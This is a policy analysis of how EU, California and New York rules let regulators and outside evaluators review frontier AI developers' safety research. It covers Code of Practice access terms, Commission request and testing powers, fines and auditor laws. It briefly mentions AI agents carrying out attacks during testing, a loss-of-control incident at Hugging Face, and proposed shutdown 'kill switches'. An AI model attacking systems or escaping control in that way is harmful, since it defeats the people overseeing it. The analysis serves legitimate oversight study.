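Appendix 4.5 covers the protection of models against theft and sabotage. It provides for regular independent security reviews "as appropriate", and only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the company is the first to judge. Such a review could find that an intruder might steal the model, but it would not assess whether a study of the model's behaviour was sound. The company may also replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains why in its report. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

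Measure 8.1 comes closer to covering the company's research, because it concerns the whole process by which the company assesses and reduces risk. It requires "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" that this process is adequate. The results go to the company's supervisory board or a similar body, but do not have to go to the AI Office. If external assurance is not appropriate, the company can satisfy the measure with an internal audit team.

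The Code defines "appropriate" by what is suitable and necessary, so "as appropriate" does not leave the decision entirely to the company. A developer whose internal auditors lacked the skills to judge its alignment studies would have trouble arguing that it needed no outside help. But the Code gives no test for when outside help is needed. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification, and offers a legal analysis and a checklist for it.

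Signatories must also assess, at least once a year after a model's release, whether their framework for managing risk is adequate and whether they have followed it. A compliance audit would cover the second question, but the Code lets companies answer it alone.

### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office sees much more than any evaluator has a right to see. A signatory must send the office its full framework within five business days of approving it. By the time the model goes on the market, the signatory must also send a Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the signatory sends an interim version without delay. The interim version covers the reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risk landscape, but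 not the detailed evaluation results, which the AI Office may not get until three weeks after the release.

The full report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and describe how the company designed, ran and scored each test. It also describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it.

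For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which let the AI Office compare a summary with some of the evidence behind it. But if a model misbehaved in 1% of its test runs, five random samples would miss the misbehaviour about 95% of the time. The company must also supply any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, but the company chooses which runs those are. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large" number of further samples, and it will usually need to do so to detect rare behaviour.

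The developer also gives the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality and to the evaluators' control over publication. It explains why it chose those evaluators, or why it used none. It either describes the access they had or arranges for them to tell the AI Office directly. Hearing from evaluators directly is useful because they and the developer may disagree about whether, for example, four days with a model was enough.

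The Code requires signatories to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. They must also keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and hand them over on request. They must keep track of their key decisions on risk too, though the ten-year period appears to apply only to the descriptions.

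The public gets far less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code gives academics no right to see the data behind a published safety claim.

### Testing the model is not reviewing the research

Anthropic's survey on automated research illustrates the difference. Outside evaluators under Appendix 3.5 could have tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job. But they would have had no right to see the survey responses, so they could not have found the missing answer that METR found. The AI Office would have received a description of the survey and its result. The rule on random samples would not have helped much, because it covers the inputs and outputs of model evaluations, and a staff survey produces neither.

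Some parts of the Code could lead to a review of research. Evaluations must be rigorous enough for other researchers to reproduce them. A company may show this through peer review, through replication by a third party, or by securely giving the AI Office its data and code. None of these methods is required, and a company may instead show it by using public interfaces and tools. Evaluators also receive past results, which could lead them to question an internal study, but their task is to test the model.

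The first draft of the Code went further, calling for independent testing before release, for instance by the AI Office and outside evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a sentence from the draft saying that this testing could also include a review of suitable parts of the evidence the company had gathered. Appendix 3.5 does not mention this option.

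The European Commission's *Commitments Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March of that year, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final safety chapter has ten. The third draft also left out key performance indicators, the measurable targets the AI Office might have used to judge whether a company was doing enough, and its chairs told stakeholders not to expect them in the final version. The chairs put more weight on reporting instead, so the final Code relies heavily on what companies write about themselves and on the AI Office's ability to read it critically.

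Critics doubt that this is enough. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. The chairs of the safety chapter had a similar concern in 2025, when they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. A defender of the Code could answer that falsifying an unredacted report to a regulator is risky, since evidence from an evaluator, an employee or a later incident may contradict it. But that risk does less to prevent honest mistakes, and the missing survey answer may well have been one.

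Developers have sometimes voluntarily gone beyond the Code. For example, OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 let four assessors review parts of its research, which Appendix 3.5 does not require. The AI Office is now considering similar arrangements. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from the same month, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", which gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The questions include whether evaluators should see models used only internally, who should grade the evaluators, and on what grounds a developer could redact their findings.

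Although the workshop can't amend the Code, it could affect what the Code requires, because "appropriate" access depends partly on the state of the art. If embedded evaluation became the state of the art, a signatory that offered its evaluators a few days of questions and answers would find it harder to call that access adequate.

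## What can the European Commission demand and inspect for itself?

The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, run its own tests on the model, order changes and impose fines. The documents can include internal safety research, but the Commission depends on the provider to find and send them. It has no right to enter the provider's offices or question staff about a model.

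Model providers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office does most of the enforcement work on the Commission's behalf.

### From a conversation to a formal request

Before using its formal powers, the AI Office can discuss a possible problem with the provider in a structured dialogue. It doesn't need evidence of a breach to do this. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Office ask about the model's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and the provider's other procedures for reducing that risk. The provider doesn't have to hand anything over at this stage, and the Act sets no fine for declining to talk. It is less clear whether a false answer could lead to a fine, because the Act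 covers false information in the same clause as formal requests.

The next step is a request under Article 91, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls "the foundation of the enforcement architecture". The Commission can ask for the documentation the provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act (activeMind.legal, *Article 91*). It does not need to suspect a breach first.

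The Commission can seek internal research under the phrase "any additional information". Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so the Commission could argue that it needs a study's raw data, transcripts and analysis code to judge whether the study met that standard. It could have asked for all 16 responses to Anthropic's survey on automated research, along with the follow-up messages, and found the missing answer that METR found. The provider could reply that the summary was enough, and the dispute would then be over whether the extra material was "necessary".

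The request must give its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm briefing. Having to identify the information limits the Commission in practice, because a regulator that has read only a Model Report may not know that an awkward study exists, and a broad request leaves the company to decide which files match it. The Commission can fine a company that ignores the request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

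### Who can prompt the Commission to act

The Commission can act on its own initiative, and the Act also gives a scientific panel of independent experts a formal way to raise concerns. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 members and that the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate is the Lead Scientific Adviser.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use any of its powers over models to assess the matter, but it does not have to.

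The panel can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider, but cannot demand them itself. It must justify the need, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks. Those tasks include warning of risks, so the panel could seek the data behind a doubtful safety study without first alleging that the provider had broken the law.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints with the AI Office. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint could give the office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, although it would not prove liability. These companies may notice a model misbehaving, but they will rarely know how the developer tested it.

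### When the Commission can test a model itself

Article 92 allows an evaluation on two grounds, and in both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. It can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after a qualified alert, so an alert is a typical reason for an investigation but not a condition of one. The second ground doesn't require the Commission to request documents first, which could save time if a dangerous model is already on the market.

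Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to the model through APIs, which let software send it requests, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the human-readable program. The article does not mention the model's weights, which are a separate set of numbers set during training.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details the access the Commission can demand. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Besides APIs and source code, access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission specifies the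 means of access and the time limit in a decision, and may set minimum speed and performance requirements so that a slow connection doesn't disrupt the tests.

The regulation also lets the Commission make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This goes further than the Code of Practice, which only bars companies from storing or analysing external evaluators' test runs without permission.

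All of this concerns access to the *model*. The regulation requires providers to give access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" needed for the evaluation. Training code might count as an element, but a staff survey, a draft paper or an argument between researchers would not. The reference to employee-level access sounds broader, and the Commission might use it to seek the internal tools staff use to study the model. A provider could answer that an implementing regulation can only set out the details of a power the Act grants, and that Article 92 grants access to a model rather than to the company's records. This reading seems stronger for documents, but that matters less because the Commission can request documents under Article 91.

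The AI Office could use the two powers together to conduct a proper research review. For a biology test like the one METR questioned in its gpt-oss review, the office could request the data under Article 91, rerun the test on the model under Article 92, and compare the results. That would check the developer's work instead of only adding a test of the office's own. Neither article would let the office compel the researcher who designed the test to explain it in person.

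Article 92 also does not resolve the earlier dispute about unreleased models. If the Act's rules for models do not cover those that a company uses only internally, the Commission will struggle to demand access to them.

### Experts whom the company does not choose

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, keep a standing list, use a public procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The provider can object in writing that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but it has no veto. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert falls short.

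In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and the expert's contracts with *any* model provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would therefore count against it even for an evaluation of a Google model. The agreement would not automatically disqualify Apollo, because the regulation requires the Commission only to consider such contracts. Some flexibility is probably unavoidable, because people who have never worked with a developer may have little experience of testing frontier models.

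Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate information security. Because they work for the Commission, they avoid the problem Bauer-Kahan described, in which evaluators hold back because they want the company to let them return.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measure from a provider where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and authorised representatives. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it.

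The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and assess systemic risk. So the Commission has no express power to order a company to redo a safety study solely because it was poor. It could fine the company for breaching Article 55, or evaluate the model itself and then require mitigation if the results were worrying enough. A company facing either prospect may well agree to redo the study.

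Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do so in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This could matter a great deal when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. However, a provider might challenge the power in court, because Article 93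 does not mention interim measures and the implementing regulation is based on provisions about how to conduct evaluations and proceedings.

### Fines and the company's defence

Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, fail to answer an Article 91 request, give false or incomplete information, refuse access to a model, or ignore a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

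Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for hiding a document is the same as for the breach that the document would prove. EU competition law caps fines at 1% of turnover for obstruction or false answers and 10% for the underlying offence, so a cartel may have more to gain by withholding evidence. The AI Act removes most of that incentive on paper. But a fine comes only at the end of a long procedure, and Article 101 provides no daily penalty to make a company hand over the material sooner.

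Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The response can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The company gets access to the Commission's file only at this point. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see nearly the whole file without redactions, on condition that they don't share the contents with the company. Neither the company nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

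Under these rules, outsiders who volunteer documents for the proceedings, such as evaluators, thereby agree that the accused company's advisers may get access to them. The Commission can withhold or redact a document in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm to the person who supplied it outweighs its importance for the defence.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information, request for model access or invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

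### Inspections of AI systems, but not of models

EU officials have much stronger powers in other fields. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs competition investigations, lets them enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain facts or documents. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act gives them similar powers over the largest online platforms and search engines, and lets them require explanations of a platform's algorithms and data handling.

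The Omnibus added this kind of inspection to the AI Act in 2026, but only for AI systems. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the inspection powers in the member states' draft as comparable to those in competition law. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page contains the final version. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Articles 90 to 94, the rules on investigating models.

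| What officials can do | Models (Articles 91 and 92) | AI systems (Article 75a) | Competition law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Examine and copy records on site | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question staff during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seal rooms or records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get access to the technology | Yes, including weights and source code | Yes, with explanations | No specific power | Yes, with explanations |
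| Impose daily penalties for refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 75* page sets out which systems the AI Office supervises. The Office has exclusive authority over systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that are built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or by another company in the same group. The Omnibus added the group companies, which stops a developer from avoiding the AI Office by moving its products to a subsidiary. It also added systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

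For these systems the AI Office can also order a company to retain documents, appoint outside auditors and recover the full cost of its work when it finds a breach. The retention power would be particularly useful for safety research, because a company might otherwise delete a study's transcripts before anyone asked for them. Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent for models.

An inspection of ChatGPT would have to concern the duties that apply to ChatGPT as a system. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, these are mainly the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A study of whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack falls under the rules for models. Officials might still come across such a study during an inspection of ChatGPT. They could probably follow it up, because Article 75a allows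 them to use what they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the model rules in Article 55. But they must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection when they conduct it, and the company could object that an inspection about transparency was a pretext.

Another limit is that officials may enter only premises in the EU, while most leading developers do much of their research in the United States. Officials can examine data stored on any medium, which might help if staff in a European office can open files held in California. Some inspections also need a national court's authorisation.

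For models, an Article 91 request can obtain the same files as an inspection if the company is honest and organised, and a bad study is often visible in its own data. A right to inspect would also let inspectors find records that nobody knew to request and ask questions on the spot. Chiodo's complaint about auditors who have a million documents and nobody to ask applies to the AI Office too. It can send the company written questions, but lawyers can draft the answers.

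### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations of models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that the recipients of this set included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار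 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) gives a different account, reporting in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that it has found a breach.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider into thinking it need not answer. Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", although it risks a fine if it answers falsely. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Mondaq treats requests to model providers as legally binding.

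In September the Commission linked its powers to the attacks by AI agents during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). There is no public sign yet that the Commission has begun an Article 92 evaluation or opened proceedings for a fine.

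How far the Commission can use these powers depends on its staff. Reading the raw data behind a single alignment study can take specialists weeks, and the Code alone has more than 20 signatory companies. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But it doesn't specify how many staff, and the resources are subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

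## Do California and New York require outside review?

Neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to let outsiders review their safety research. California makes large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so. New York's law takes a similar approach. In September 2026, California adopted rules for AI auditors, but they don't require any developer to hire one.

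California's choices are unusually important because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. A California law could cover the offices where much of the research happens, while EU officials can enter only premises in the EU.

### The audit duty that California dropped

*SB 1047*, a 2024 bill in the California Legislature, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the bill's rules. One rule would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", or from using it for much beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

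This was formally a compliance audit, but in practice it might have come close to a research review, because the auditor could hardly have judged whether a risk was unreasonable without reading the developer's safety studies. According to the bill digest on LegiPlex, the developer would also have had to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and show it to the state's Attorney General on request.

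Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the bill's approach, he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems regardless of how people use them. Both objections are to the bill's general design, and apply to an audit duty only as part of that design.

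Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of researchers to propose a framework, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) released their report the following June. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* summarises the report's approach as "trust but verify". The researchers criticised companies for discouraging independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. They favoured a legal "safe harbor" to protect independent evaluation.

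The legislature's next attempt, SB 53, initially kept an audit requirement. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent third-party audits in the August 2025 draft. That section was gone when Newsom signed the bill a month later, exactly a year after his veto. During the bill's passage, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had described it as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047.

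### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to frontier developers, but most of its duties fall only on large ones. Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards.

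The law does not require a developer to use third parties, nor does it specify how many to use or what they should see. A developer could probably comply by writing that it relies on its own staff, since that describes an approach.

A developer must comply with its own framework, so if it promises outside testing before every release and then skips it, it breaks the law. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

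When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires it to publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can comply by truthfully answering "not at all", so the law requires it to disclose outside review but not to obtain it. The disclosure is still useful because customers and legislators can compare developers, and few companies will want to admit that nobody outside checked their work. But readers may learn only that an evaluator took part, and not, for example, that the company gave it four days and withheld the data.

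A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. For internal use, large developers must instead send summaries of their risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California officials therefore learn about models that the EU's rules may not cover.

Under SB 53, the office receives only a brief summary written by the developer. The law doesn't require the summary to mention outside evaluators, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. The law also gives the office no specific power to demand the study behind the summary, so an official who found a claim implausible would have to rely on other powers or on the company's cooperation.

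### The ban on false statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This part of SB 53 comes closest to regulating the quality of safety research. The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so good faith alone is not a defence. If a company sincerely believed a study that no competent researcher would have relied on, the Attorney General could argue that repeating the study's conclusion in public was unreasonable.

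Such a case would be difficult. In its survey on automated research, for example, Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. A lawyer for the state might call the published result misleading. Anthropic could reply that the error was not material, since METR agreed with the overall conclusion, and that treating an unclear answer as a no was reasonable.

The Attorney General would also have little reason to suspect that a developer's confident claim rested on a weak study unless an outside reviewer or an employee spoke up. SB 53 protects some employees who do. The ban would work much better alongside a duty to obtain outside review, because reviewers would find the evidence needed to enforce it.

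### New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

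As amended, the RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, release transparency reports and report serious incidents, in most cases within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but the act does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

New York's bill, as introduced in 2025, called for an annual third-party audit, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill in June of that year. The later negotiations with Governor Hochul therefore cannot explain its removal. The veto of California's SB 1047 a few months earlier may have made the sponsors wary of audits, but this is an inference.

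### Registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Their requirements apply to auditors and the state agency that oversees them, rather than to developers, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements". That same summer, Illinois passed a law requiring large developers to undergo an annual audit.

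The first law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

That definition describes a compliance audit. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its published framework would probably need to register, because SB 53 makes the framework binding. A group that only tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack probably would not. A research review such as METR's might require registration, depending on whether the reviewer also assessed a control that state law requires.

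Registered auditors must meet several rules on independence:

- They may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a safety process that they designed for the company.
- They may not assign a person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.
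- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while it is under way.

The last rule was stricter in earlier drafts, which barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, they can start negotiating once their part in the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to join a developer may have a reason to be lenient. This is a realistic worry because many people who can assess frontier models could also work at the companies that build them.

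AB 1405 is more demanding about what an audit report contains. The auditor must report the results with the documentation needed to support them and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for any deficiencies. The auditor must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope, and disclose any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access provided. If a company refused to share the raw data behind a study the auditor needed to examine, the auditor would have to record that in the report.

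Under AB 1405, the report goes to the company that ordered the audit, and the auditor does not have to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, and the Government Operations Agency can obtain information if it investigates a complaint against the auditor. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. The law gives the agency no comparable power over the developer, and the auditor no right to enter a company or see its research.

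### A credential that developers can ignore

The second law creates a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The same state agency grants this status and can revoke it, for instance because of a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

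This expertise is closer to what a research review needs, since someone who can choose sound methods can also recognise flawed ones. But an IVO does not have to apply it to any particular developer. Its annual report to the agency and the legislature covers its own standards, governance and funding, and does not have to include its findings about the companies it assessed.

SB 813 also states explicitly that developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before building, releasing or running a model in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

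The law instead offers a possible advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law firm briefing on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers far more legal protection. The March 2025 version gave them immunity from civil claims over a model that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), by May certification created only a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning that a court would have assumed the developer was careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

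The final clause makes no such assumption, and it may not always help the developer. It refers to whether an audit was performed, not to how well the company did. An injured person might use the same audit to show that the company knew about a fault and ignored it, so developers' lawyers could reasonably conclude that an unfavourable audit is worse than none. The final clause gives companies less reason to hire an IVO than the immunity proposal would have, but under that proposal a lenient certifier could have left victims with no claim.

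The clause will also have little effect until the state identifies standards. A mid-2026 draft, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI. The final law instead gives the task of identifying standards to the Government Operations Agency, which must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

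### The governor's order and the experts' advice

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, instead of 1 January 2028. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for key work on the registry, 13 months before the statute's deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

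The order imposes no new duty on developers. It asked a group of experts whether state law should change, and Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four proposals for them to consider:

- placing an IVO inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- having the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to standards that an IVO considers adequate;
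- requiring a "kill switch" to shut down a frontier model, with an IVO checking that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a loss of control like the attack on Hugging Face.

The second proposal would change SB 53 most directly. A developer now assesses its own model and publishes a summary. If an IVO had to verify the risk assessment behind that summary, it might examine the underlying studies or only check that the company had followed an approved procedure, depending on the standard it used.

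The four experts' recommendations came out on 18 November 2026. They want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment" (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). This would go well beyond the EU Code, which asks for outside testing mainly around a model's release. The experts also want the state to license IVOs and want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

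The governor's announcement does not say whether the group supported placing evaluators inside the companies. Verification during training would still require access to models long before release, and so probably regular contact with the people who train them. Several developers have already voluntarily pledged to host evaluators, which could make a rule requiring it easier to introduce.

None of this is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His promise did not mention independent testing. Anthropic said it was encouraged to see the recommendations advance the discussion of independent evaluation.

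### The case for "trust but verify"

The Carnegie study, published a week before the experts' recommendations, defends SB 53's approach. It argues that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act before they understand AI's risks, but that serious harm may occur while they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

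On this view, a detailed audit duty enacted in 2025 might have entrenched poor methods in law. METR's two very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol support this argument by showing how hard frontier models are to measure. A statute that required auditors to use one scoring rule could have been obsolete within months.

Under SB 53, officials receive summaries from companies and can punish false statements, but they have no routine way to compare a summary with the research. The evidence they get about safety studies is therefore mostly selected by the companies. Ziosi and her colleagues accept that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and say that further measures should follow SB 53. Their careers show how small this field is. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which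 receives the companies' summaries.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rejects the approach more firmly, arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves report growing biological and cyber risks. The public also seems to want more. In a spring 2026 Carnegie survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models.

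### Would California's auditors be any good?

Even some supporters of outside review have doubts about auditors paid by the developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

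SB 813 only partly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its own reviewer. An independent verification organization (IVO) may charge the company market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. This stops a company from paying for a favourable result, but a company that dislikes the result can still hire a different IVO the next year. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The governor's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would more directly address the problem of companies shopping around for a favourable reviewer.

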